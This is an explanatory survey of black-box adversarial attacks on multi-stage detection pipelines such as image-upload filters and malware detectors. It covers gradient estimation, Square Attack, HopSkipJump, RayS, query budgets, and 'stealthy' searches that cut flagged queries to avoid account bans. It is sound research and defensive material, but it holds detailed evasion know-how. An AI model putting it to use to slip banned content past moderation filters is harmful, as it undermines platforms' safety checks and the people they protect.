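# Black-box adversarial attacks on multi-stage detection systems: query cost and transferability

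## Detection pipelines and attackers who cannot see inside them

A *detection pipeline* passes an input through two or more stages to decide whether to accept it. Each *stage* is a preprocessor that converts the input to a standard form, a router that picks the next component, a trained classifier, or a hand-written rule. Mail providers use these pipelines to block malware, image hosts use them to block banned pictures, and language model companies use them to block requests for dangerous help.

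Attackers try to get a forbidden input through a detection pipeline by altering it until the pipeline makes a mistake. Most have only *black-box access*, which means they see the target's outputs but not its weights (the numbers set by training) or its gradients (the derivatives that show how each part of the input affects the output). They can test altered inputs on the live system and learn from its outputs, and the number of queries this takes is the query cost. They can also prepare inputs on their own models. Transferability is the degree to which those inputs also work on the target.

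Real attackers can use cruder methods than those studied in research. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial phishing-page detector in which several models examine different aspects of an image and human analysts review the uncertain cases. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using an optimisation algorithm.

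### A filter with three stages

Suppose an image host wants to block weapons advertisements. Its filter first resizes each upload to 224×224 pixels. A fast classifier then computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the picture is to be banned, and a slower, more accurate classifier also scores the resized picture.

The pipeline resizes images because most image classifiers take inputs of one fixed size. VGG19 and ResNet, two standard networks, require exactly 224×224 pixels (*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, 2023). *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) includes such steps in the analysis by writing the target as f ∘ t, a classifier f applied to the output of a preprocessor t. The simplest kind of resizing keeps some pixels and drops the rest. When it reduces a 1024×1024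 upload to 224×224, it keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, so more than 95% of the upload has no influence on the decision. An attacker who does not know this will spend most of their effort on pixels that the resizing discards.

The resize step can also be a weakness. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes small changes to a large picture so that it looks the same to a person but shrinks to a different picture. The classifiers may then be correct about the shrunken picture they receive.

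### How the stages combine

The plainest rule is that *all must accept*. Let x be the upload and t(x) its resized version, and let a₁ and a₂ stand for the decisions of the fast and the slow classifier, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The filter's decision is

A(x) = a₁(t(x)) · a₂(t(x)).

The product is 1 only if both factors are 1. If each classifier rejects at a score of 0.5 or more, a picture with scores of 0.3 and 0.8 is rejected by the second classifier. With n deciding stages, the product has n factors, and an attacker needs a single input that makes all of them 1.

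Under a *routing* rule, one stage chooses which stage comes next. The host might replace the fast classifier with a model that separates photographs from drawings and sends each kind to its own specialist classifier. A banned photograph that the router misclassifies as a drawing goes to a classifier that may never have been trained on such photographs.

An *early-exit* rule lets a stage end the process before later stages run. If the filter stops only when the fast classifier rejects a picture, every decision is the same as under the all-must-accept rule, and the host saves computing time. If the filter also stops when the fast classifier is confident that a picture is harmless, say at a score below 0.1, then a banned picture that scores 0.05 is accepted without reaching the slow classifier.

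Stages can also *vote*. This sounds safer than it is. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had five models of different types classify handwritten digits and took the most frequent answer. Inputs that they had altered to mislead just one of the five, a logistic regression model, made the vote wrong in 44.14% of cases. The reason is not hard to find: a support vector machine and a decision tree, two of the other voters, got 91.43% and 87.42% of those same inputs wrong. (Presumably the vote held up as well as it did because voters who are wrong about a digit need not agree on the wrong digit. A filter that only accepts or rejects has no such cushion, since there is just one way to be wrong.)

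### The limit on change

An *adversarial example* is an input changed within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. The limit has to be there, because without one the attacker could replace the weapon advertisement with a photograph of a lake and claim a success. For images, researchers usually write the changed input as x′ = x + δ and require

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Two measures dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts every one of them by 4/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.016 and the ℓ₂ norm about 6.1. Few people would notice the difference.

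Researchers also distinguish *untargeted* attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong class, from *targeted* attacks, where the attacker wants a specific one. The two are equivalent for a filter with only two classes, because each input has only one wrong class.

Limiting pixel distance works for images because a small numerical change nearly always leaves the picture looking the same. This isn't true of files and text. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while a programmer can rewrite thousands of bytes without affecting what the program does. Similarly, deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but a full paraphrase can preserve it with hardly any of the same words. A distance limit on files or text would therefore forbid harmless changes and allow ones that break the program or change the meaning.

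In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set four conditions for attacks that modify real objects such as programs. The attacker must specify which transformations are available, for instance adding code but never removing it. The changed object must keep its meaning, which for a program can be checked with automated tests. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive preprocessing outside the learned model, such as the removal of code that never runs. They fault an earlier attack on Android malware detectors because it only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, and a preprocessor that looks for unused permissions could remove them. An attack that evades a malware classifier can therefore still fail against the full pipeline.

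A malware classifier typically works on a list of numerical features extracted from a program, and this extraction usually cannot be reversed. An attacker may therefore compute exactly which feature values would pass as benign and still have no program that produces them.

### What the attacker gets back

A *query* is one input submitted to the target system, together with the answer it returns. An attacker with full access, also called white-box access, can inspect the weights and gradients and so does not depend on these answers. *Score-based* attacks use the model's numerical scores, while *decision-based* attacks use only the final decision. In the image filter, an attacker who sees scores learns that a small change helped because it lowered the fast classifier's score from 0.81 to 0.78. An attacker who sees only decisions gets "rejected" both before and after the change, and cannot tell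 that it helped.

Many services fall between these cases. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that commercial interfaces often return scores for only the few most likely classes, but they found only one attack designed for that situation. They built another. With a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignores scores. Existing algorithms do not always make use of extra information that should help an attacker.

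These levels of access describe what a single model reveals. A pipeline can also provide *stage feedback*, which is information about which stage rejected an input. The image host might return one message when the fast classifier rejects an upload and another when the slow one does. An attacker then knows when a change has beaten the fast classifier, even though the image is still rejected, and can keep that change while working on the rest of the pipeline. If the host returns the same message for every rejection, the attacker can't see partial progress from the message. Response time may still reveal it if the filter stops at the first rejection, because a quick answer points to the fast classifier and a slow answer to the slow one.

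### Querying and transfer

In a query attack, the attacker submits a changed version of the banned picture and uses the target's answer to choose the next version. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms. Score-based attacks start from the original picture and use the target's score to guide changes, within the limit, until the decision changes. Decision-based attacks start with a picture so heavily altered that it already passes, then reduce the alteration for as long as the picture still passes. Both need many queries. A *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker may make for one input or one campaign, and it may be set by a rate limit, a price per call or the fear of discovery. Discovery depends mainly on *flagged queries*, those that the target classifies as bad, whatever the input really is. An account that uploads three hundred pictures in an hour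 may only look busy, but the host has good reason to investigate if the filter rejects two hundred of them as weapon advertisements.

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker searches for a misleading change using a *surrogate*, a model they take or train to stand in for the target or one of its stages. They can use the surrogate's gradients to compute the change within the limit that misleads it most, then submit the result to the real system. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. The attacker may query the target once per picture, or submit only the final input if there is no way to test beforehand. However, the attack may not transfer. Against the three-stage filter, a picture that fools a surrogate for the fast classifier may fail at the slow one, or the resizing may spoil it. Some attackers combine transfer with querying, for example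 by using a surrogate to find a good starting point for queries.

### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs for which an attack produces a valid evasion. The *robust rate* is the share for which no permitted change evades the system. The two can add up to less than 100%, because an attack can fail to find an evasion that exists, but people often treat one as 100% minus the other.

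In one example, a filter rejects all ten banned pictures in their original form. Attack A gets seven of them accepted, but it smears one so badly that the change exceeds the limit. That leaves six valid evasions, a success rate of 60%. The robust rate is then at most 40%, and it could be lower because attack A may have missed evasions that exist. Attack B, under the same limit, succeeds on seven pictures, including two on which A had no valid evasion. Together the attacks succeed on eight pictures, so the robust rate is at most 20%. Further attacks on the remaining two can lower this upper bound, but a lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change works on a given picture. A proof for one of the two would put the robust rate at either 10% or 20%.

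### Origins, and what the early tests left out

Attacks on learned filters are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues, in their 2025 taxonomy, trace evasion of spam filters back to 2004. The surrogate approach to unseen neural networks dates from February 2016, when Papernot, Jha and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate on inputs they had generated themselves and labels that the target returned. The 2025 taxonomy calls these queries score-based, but in the paper's threat model the attacker sees only labels. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial inputs crafted with the surrogate. Before that paper appeared at a conference in April 2017, *Transferability in Machine Learning* reported misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models hosted by Amazon and Google, with 800 queries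 to each target. A transfer attack therefore has a query cost when the attacker has to build the surrogate from the target's answers.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017; published at ICLR 2018) introduced the Boundary Attack. The paper claims it is the first *effective* decision-based attack for complex models and natural images. It is often described as the first decision-based attack of any kind, but the paper cites earlier ones that worked only on simple kinds of classifier.

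Most of the work that followed tested classifiers on their own. When Sitawarin and colleagues placed a single preprocessor in front of a ResNet, the average ℓ₂ change that a standard decision-based attack needed rose from 3.7 to 28.5. Part of this increase came from the size of the input image. For one attack algorithm, resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels raised the figure from 3.6 to 16.5. That factor of 4.6 matches the ratio of the two image sizes, because the attack spread its change evenly over the larger image, including pixels that the resizing discarded. Attacks that first identified the preprocessor, often with a few hundred queries, did as well as attacks on the model alone.

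Tests of transfer had the same gap. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier experiments often fed altered images straight into the target model, skipping its usual resizing and cropping. The targets looked less vulnerable when those steps were restored. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a similar effect for Magika, a model that identifies file types and reads only certain bytes of each file. Transfer succeeded far less often when the target read bytes from positions unknown to the attacker. But the success rate returned to nearly 100% once the attacker made larger changes than those used in training, so the hidden preprocessing increased the size of the change required without removing the weakness.

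## Attacks that search by querying the target

The number of queries an attack needs depends on how much the attacker learns from each answer. Numerical scores are the easier case.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient of the score and shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers it. If the attacker can see only the scores, the gradient has to be estimated. The obvious way is to raise and lower one pixel value at a time and record how the score changes, which takes two queries per value. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating the gradient for a single step takes 301,056 queries.

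Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, shifted all the pixel values at once, in random directions. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), an older technique for optimising a function without its derivatives. Let L be the number the attacker wants to lower, such as the score of the fast classifier in the image host's filter. The attacker draws m random directions u₁, …, uₘ, each a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution with one entry per pixel value. For each direction they submit two pictures, one a small distance σ forwards and one the same distance backwards. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the estimate in closed form:

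g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

If σ is 0.001 and the two scores are 0.8103 and 0.8097, their difference divided by 2σ is 0.3, so this direction gets a weight of 0.3 in the average. A direction along which the score falls gets a negative weight, and one that doesn't change the score gets a weight of zero. Because the random directions aren't biased towards any part of the picture, the average approaches the true gradient as m grows, though slightly blurred because σ isn't zero.

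Without the pairing, the forward query alone would give a weight of 0.8103 divided by 0.001, or about 810, nearly all of it from the picture's original score. Averaging over enough directions would eventually cancel out the original score's contribution, but it would take far more queries.

The attacker then moves each pixel value a fixed small step η against the sign of the estimate, and clips the result so that no value strays more than ε from the original:

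xₜ = clip(xₜ₋₁ − η · sign(g))

The estimate is crude. With 50 pairs of queries in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(50/150,528), or 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is good enough because each step only has to reduce the loss, and the attacker can take many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They tried to make the Inception v3 network assign a randomly chosen wrong class to each picture, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. They report that earlier methods needed on the order of millions.

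### Random search

An attacker can also search without a gradient by making random changes one at a time and keeping only those that improve the score. This can be hopeless or very efficient, depending on which random changes the attacker tries. The best-known attack of this kind is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019).

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by the full ε. In each round it picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside the square to +ε or −ε for each colour channel, and makes one query. The attacker keeps the new square if it shrinks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and stops when the margin drops below zero. On a 224×224 picture, the squares start about 50 pixels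 wide and, with a budget of 10,000 queries, shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels.

Successful changes under an ℓ∞ limit tend to shift nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, so the attack tries only shifts of that size. It uses squares because the first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when all the pixels under it change together, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average rose from 73 queries to 339. When they replaced the initial stripes with a random start, the median rose from 11 queries to 26.

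Those figures are for an ordinary ResNet-50, on which the attack succeeded for every picture at ε = 0.05. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727 queries on the same network and failed on 1.4% of the pictures. Against another network, VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the median for Square Attack was a single query. The opening stripes were already enough for at least half the pictures. (None of this compares directly with the 11,550 queries above, because Square Attack was free to reach any wrong class here.)

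These averages cover only successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Under an ℓ₂ limit on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images, presumably the hard ones, while Square Attack failed on only 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

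Another advantage of random search over gradient estimation is that it doesn't rely on gradients. Some defences make a model's gradients useless for finding errors, a flaw known as gradient masking, and estimating those gradients doesn't help. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier already known to have this flaw. Under an ℓ₂ limit of 2.0, a white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts left 59.8% of the digits correctly classified. One run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries per digit, left 16.7%.

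### Attacks that see only decisions

When the filter returns no scores, small changes to a picture alter its answer only near the *decision boundary*, the surface between the pictures it accepts and those it rejects. Decision-based attacks find this surface and search along it.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the steps most of these attacks share. The attacker picks a direction away from the original image and measures the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. The attacker then looks for a change of direction that would shorten this distance, chooses how far to turn, and measures again.

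The measurement is usually a binary search. Suppose the attacker has blended a banned picture with noise until the filter accepts it, at an ℓ₂ distance of 40 from the original. Along the straight line between the two pictures the filter begins to accept at a distance of 13.7, which the attacker doesn't know. They always query the midpoint of the range that remains:

| Query | Distance | Answer | Boundary lies between |
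|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | accepted | 0 and 20 |
| 2 | 10 | rejected | 10 and 20 |
| 3 | 15 | accepted | 10 and 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | rejected | 12.5 and 15 |
| 5 | 13.75 | accepted | 12.5 and 13.75 |
| 6 | 13.125 | rejected | 13.125 and 13.75 |

After six queries the range has shrunk from 40 to 0.625, and the attacker holds an accepted picture at 13.75. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of the starting distance, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For ℓ₂ attacks, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) continues until the range is d^(−3/2) of the starting distance, where d is the number of pixel values. This takes 26 queries for a 224×224 colour picture, and only three more for one with twice the width and height.

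This assumes that the line crosses the boundary only once. If it crosses several times, the binary search finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Sign-OPT* that, in general, the attacker has to scan the line in small steps before the binary search.

HopSkipJump, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, shows how an attacker finds a better direction from yes-or-no answers. Starting from a picture x_b on the boundary, the attacker submits B copies, each with a small random shift of length δ. About half pass. The attacker averages the shifts, counting the accepted ones as positive and the rejected ones as negative:

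v = (1/B) · Σᵢ φ(x_b + δuᵢ) · uᵢ, where φ is +1 for "accepted" and −1 for "rejected".

This estimate has the same form as the NES estimate, but uses a single bit in place of a difference in scores. The average v points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the accepted region. The attacker moves the picture in that direction, halving the step until the result passes, and then runs a binary search back towards the original. The new boundary picture should lie closer to the original than x_b, unless x_b was already as close as possible. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because later rounds need a more accurate direction.

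### Where five algorithms spend their queries

Debenedetti and colleagues break the best-known decision-based attacks down into *checks*, each a single query that tests whether a particular picture passes, and *distance measurements*, each of which requires a whole binary search.

Boundary Attack, Brendel and colleagues' 2017 algorithm, only checks whether a picture passes. It makes a small random move that brings the picture closer to the original, keeps the result if it passes, and discards it otherwise. Chen and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, since rejected moves also show where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump includes the rejected moves in its average.

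OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, treats the problem as ordinary optimisation. It defines g(θ) as the distance to the boundary in direction θ and tries to minimise g by estimating its gradient. Computing each value of g requires a binary search. If a search takes ten queries, trying 100 directions takes 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that one query is enough to learn whether a new direction is better. If the boundary lies at 13.7 in the current direction, the attacker submits a picture at distance 13.7 in the new one. If it passes, the boundary there is nearer than 13.7. The attacker doesn't learn how much nearer, so the gradient estimate is noisier than OPT's, but each direction takes a tenth as many queries, so the attacker can try many more. Sign-OPT still uses queries to measure distances when it chooses a step size, whereas HopSkipJump chooses one with a few halvings.

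Chen and Gu (2020) designed RayS for the ℓ∞ limit. The attack estimates no gradient and considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, then reverses one block of the picture at a time, with large blocks first and smaller ones later. The attacker tests each reversal with a single query at the best distance found so far, and runs a binary search only if that test succeeds. Moving every value equally far is also what makes Square Attack efficient.

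Debenedetti and colleagues ran all five attacks on ImageNet pictures against a ResNet-50, accepting any wrong class. They report the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to a fixed size, and how each attack divided its queries between the two operations:

| Attack | Size of change | Median total queries | Spent on checks | Spent on distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
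| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ = 10 | 4,555 | 100% | 0% |
| OPT | ℓ₂ = 10 | 9,731 | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ = 10 | 2,873 | 77% | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ = 10 | 1,752 | 93% | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 3,591 | 92% | 8% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 328 | 36% | 64% |

The query counts of 1,752 for HopSkipJump and 328 for RayS don't show that RayS is five times as efficient, because HopSkipJump was tested under an ℓ₂ limit and RayS under an ℓ∞ limit. Neither limit is always stricter. A change with an ℓ₂ norm of 10 can turn 100 pixel values from black to white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Shifting all 150,528 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ₂ norm of about 12.2. Under the same ℓ∞ limit, RayS needed about one-eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump. However, RayS searches greedily and gets stuck, so with enough queries HopSkipJump finds smaller changes than RayS can.

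The totals also depend on how researchers run the attacks. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, also with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ₂ distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was at 31.95 after 5,000. In the later study by Debenedetti and colleagues, Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries to reach 10. They had adopted some improved settings from Sitawarin and colleagues, which may explain part of the gap. The ranking of attacks can also change with the query budget. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OPT had a smaller median distance than Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries (13.91 against 31.95) but a larger one after 20,000 (5.26 against 2.71). A query count is therefore hard to interpret without the limit on change, the network and the attack settings.

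These figures are now mostly outdated. Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks published between 2017 and 2023 under common conditions. They ranked CISA first among the decision-based attacks and MCG first among the score-based ones. MCG uses surrogates as well as queries, and they found that score-based attacks that do this need the fewest queries. They also found that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two more complex networks, resist query attacks better than ResNet-50 does. Query counts measured on a ResNet-50 may therefore be too low for a filter built on a newer network.

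Newer attacks don't always aim for fewer queries. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) set out to change few pixels and choose them precisely. Their attack visits pixels one by one in an order taken from a surrogate model, and at each pixel it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour channels. One pass over a 32×32 image takes 8,192 queries, and a pass over a 224×224 image would take 401,408.

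### Feedback between scores and decisions

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when the service hides some of its scores. With the same goal and the same limit of 0.05, the median rose from 11,550 queries when every score was visible to 49,624 when the service returned only the top class and its score. In the second case, the attacker starts with an image of the desired wrong class, so that the one visible score is for that class, and gradually blends in the original image.

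With only the top label visible, the median was 2.7 million queries. The attacker had to make up for the missing score by submitting many noisy copies of each picture and counting how often the classifier still returned the desired label. This figure comes from one early method, and later decision-based attacks use queries more efficiently. Even so, when Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on the same kind of task with a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ change after 20,000 queries was 0.091, still well above 0.05.

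In object detectors, for example, a later stage determines what the attacker sees. A detector marks each object in a picture with a box, a label and a score. It first proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and then a filtering stage called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, studied an attacker who sees only the surviving boxes and the top score of each. They describe this setting as between score-based and decision-based attacks.

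Suppose a detector proposes two boxes for a pedestrian, with scores of 0.92 and 0.90, and deletes the second. The attacker finds a change that cuts the first score to 0.40, so the detector now outputs the 0.90 box instead. The change almost eliminated the first box, but the attacker sees only a box in nearly the same position with a score 0.02 lower. Even with real-valued scores, the attacker can't tell how many deleted boxes could still replace the visible one.

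Liang and colleagues adapted several attacks to this setting and allowed each about 4,000 queries per picture, with changes of up to 0.05. They measured success by mean average precision, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a detector's boxes and labels match the real objects. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 0.51 on the original pictures. NES lowered this only to 0.49, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.28 and their own attack to 0.21. Their attack is a random search that changes several patches at once and concentrates on areas where the detector reports an object. It gives the two halves of each patch opposite signs to break up the hidden boxes too. On another detector, FCOS, Square Attack did slightly better than theirs.

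Square Attack averaged 3,786 queries per picture on Faster R-CNN, close to the query cap, compared with 73 on an ordinary classifier at the same ε. Some of the increase arises because the attacker has to deal with every object in the picture instead of one label, so it is not all due to the filtering stage.

### How few queries could be enough

Each answer of "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one bit of information, and this puts a floor under the number of queries. After q answers an attacker has seen one of at most 2^q possible sequences. If they follow a fixed rule, they can end up with at most 2^q different final pictures. Now suppose the target could be any one of N filters that the attacker can't tell apart in advance, and that no single picture evades more than M of them. To be sure of success the attacker needs 2^q · M ≥ N, which means

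q ≥ log₂(N/M).

With a million possible filters, each with a different solution, the minimum is 20 queries if each answer is only yes or no. More detailed feedback lowers that minimum. A score from 0 to 1 rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and carries up to 6.7 bits, so three such answers could be enough in principle.

Binary search reaches this floor exactly, since it picks one of 1,024 intervals with ten queries. RayS needs a median of only 328 queries to find a direction, even though it chooses among 2^150,528 patterns of up and down. Identifying one particular pattern would take at least 150,528 queries, but a great many patterns work, so M is enormous. The extreme case is the VGG-16 network on which the opening stripes of Square Attack usually worked at once, leaving the attacker almost nothing to learn.

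The floor can also be far too low. If the filter accepts exactly one of a million candidate pictures, and there is no pattern to which one, each rejection rules out only one candidate. The attacker then needs about 500,000 queries on average, but the formula gives 20. Almost every answer is "rejected", and an answer the attacker could have predicted carries almost no information. A query yields a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. HopSkipJump comes close to this by sampling around a point on the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 84% of Boundary Attack's queries were rejected, and at that rate an answer carries at most 0.63 bits on average.

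A proven lower bound on queries applies to an assumed family of targets. It shows that any attacker who knows only that the target belongs to the family will need many queries for at least one member. Some of the best-known results come from gradient-free optimisation. Chen and colleagues cite work by Duchi and others that established the optimal rates for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's score isn't convex in the pixel values. These results also count the queries needed to get close to the minimum, whereas an attacker can stop as soon as the score drops below the filter's threshold. To apply such a bound to a real filter, a defender would have to show that the filter is as hard as the worst member of the family, and that the attacker has no surrogate or other prior knowledge to narrow the family down.

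The theorems that accompany the attacks themselves are of a different kind. They state how many queries are sufficient for one particular algorithm, and other algorithms may need fewer. Cheng and colleagues proved that, if the distance function g is smooth and its gradient bounded, the expected size of that gradient after T rounds of Sign-OPT, with Q checks in each, is at most of the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

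Ignoring constants, the second term drops below 1 only when Q exceeds d², which is about 23 billion checks per round for a 224×224 colour image. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 2,873 queries for the whole attack.

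## What a query costs the attacker

The query counts so far treat every query alike, which is reasonable if the attacker pays only a fixed fee per call. But an image host publishes the pictures its filter accepts and may penalize an account that uploads rejected ones, so two attacks with the same query count can differ greatly in cost.

### Two prices

Debenedetti and colleagues give every query a base cost c₀, which covers things like bandwidth and time lost to rate limits. Every flagged query carries a penalty c_flagged on top:

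cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total counts all queries, including the flagged ones.

The penalty is large because a flagged query can lead to throttling, human review or a ban, and a banned attacker has to obtain a new account. Under the policies that Debenedetti and colleagues consulted in 2023, Meta let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album but stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. X allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts for repeated violations, which Debenedetti and colleagues guess means five to ten. They estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The estimate assumes that new accounts are the attacker's main expense and that the attack should take no more than a few days.

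This example uses a penalty of 1,000 base costs and the two attacks that the previous section compared under the same ℓ∞ limit. HopSkipJump made 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, and RayS made 328, of which 244 were flagged.

HopSkipJump: 3,591 + 1,789 × 1,000 = 1,792,591

RayS: 328 + 244 × 1,000 = 244,328

HopSkipJump makes 10.9 times as many queries as RayS but costs only about 7.3 times as much, because the classifier flags 74% of RayS's queries and 50% of HopSkipJump's. OPT makes 2.1 times as many queries as Boundary Attack, but at this penalty it costs only 1.3 times as much.

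Score-based attacks usually start from the banned picture itself, so nearly all their queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore call them "blatantly non-stealthy", but their own formula uses the number of flagged queries, not the share. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 and stops at the first picture that passes, so about 72 of its queries would be flagged. That is fewer than RayS needs, although Square Attack was allowed to change the picture more. The better reason to set score-based attacks aside is that a security filter may never return scores.

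### Dropping fewer eggs

About half the queries in a binary search for the decision boundary fall on the rejected side. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that avoiding these queries is equivalent to a well-known puzzle, in which someone wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With plenty of eggs, they can use a binary search. With only one, they must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks. With two, they can go up several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then return to the last safe floor and go up one floor at a time from there.

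In terms of the egg-drop problem, a flagged query corresponds to a broken egg, and the ground floor corresponds to an image altered so heavily that the filter accepts it. The attacker starts from that image and moves towards the original. The table compares the previous section's binary search, from a distance of 40 to a boundary at 13.7, with the two alternatives, using single steps of 0.625 and strides of 5. Costs are in multiples of c₀.

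| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost at a penalty of 10 | Cost at a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6 | 3 | 36 | 3,006 |
| Strides, then single steps | 9 | 2 | 29 | 2,009 |
| Single steps only | 43 | 1 | 53 | 1,043 |

The trade-off gets worse as the attacker measures more finely. If the attacker divides the line into 10,000 intervals, checking one interval at a time can take 10,000 queries and the two-stage search about 200, while a binary search takes 14.

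Single-step searches only help with distance measurements. When an attack checks individual images near the boundary, about half of them get flagged, so the attacker learns two bits per flagged query on average. A distance measurement accurate to one part in a thousand yields about ten bits and needs only one flagged query. OPT gains the most because it uses nearly all its queries for distance measurements. Single-step searches cut the median number of flagged queries it needs to reach an ℓ₂ change of 10 from 4,975 to 686. Ordinary HopSkipJump needs 953.

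Debenedetti and colleagues also prove convergence bounds in which OPT's gradient estimate needs d² times fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's, where d is the number of pixel values. In their experiment the factor was only 2.2, since Sign-OPT needs far fewer queries in practice than its bound allows.

### When the exchange pays

In tests, these "stealthy" versions made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. The increase in unflagged queries varied much more. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump replaces the checks that estimate the boundary's direction with OPT's distance measurements. This reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400.

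Suppose a new version of an attack saves F flagged queries and adds U unflagged ones. Each flagged query it avoids saves both the base cost and the penalty, so the exchange pays if

F · (c₀ + c_flagged) > U · c₀, which means c_flagged / c₀ > U/F − 1.

On ImageNet, the stealthy version of HopSkipJump is reported to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 611, and to increase unflagged queries by a factor of 1,419, from 799 to about 1.13 million. It makes about 3,300 extra unflagged queries for each flagged query it avoids, so it saves the attacker money only if the penalty for a flagged query exceeds roughly 3,300 times the base cost of a query. At a penalty of 1,000 base costs, the stealthy version costs 1.8 times as much as the original, and at 10,000 it costs about a quarter less. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the penalty on real platforms is between 1,000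 and 10,000 base costs, a range too wide to show whether this version is worth using.

The same calculation for other versions gives very different thresholds:

| Attack and search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Pays if the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, OPT's estimate | 953 → 611 | 799 → 1.13 million | 3,300 base costs |
| OPT, single steps | 4,975 → 686 | 4,756 → 1.67 million | 390 base costs |
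| RayS, single steps | 244 → 103 | 84 → 287 | 0.4 base costs |
| RayS, two stages | 244 → 138 | 84 → 77 | always pays |

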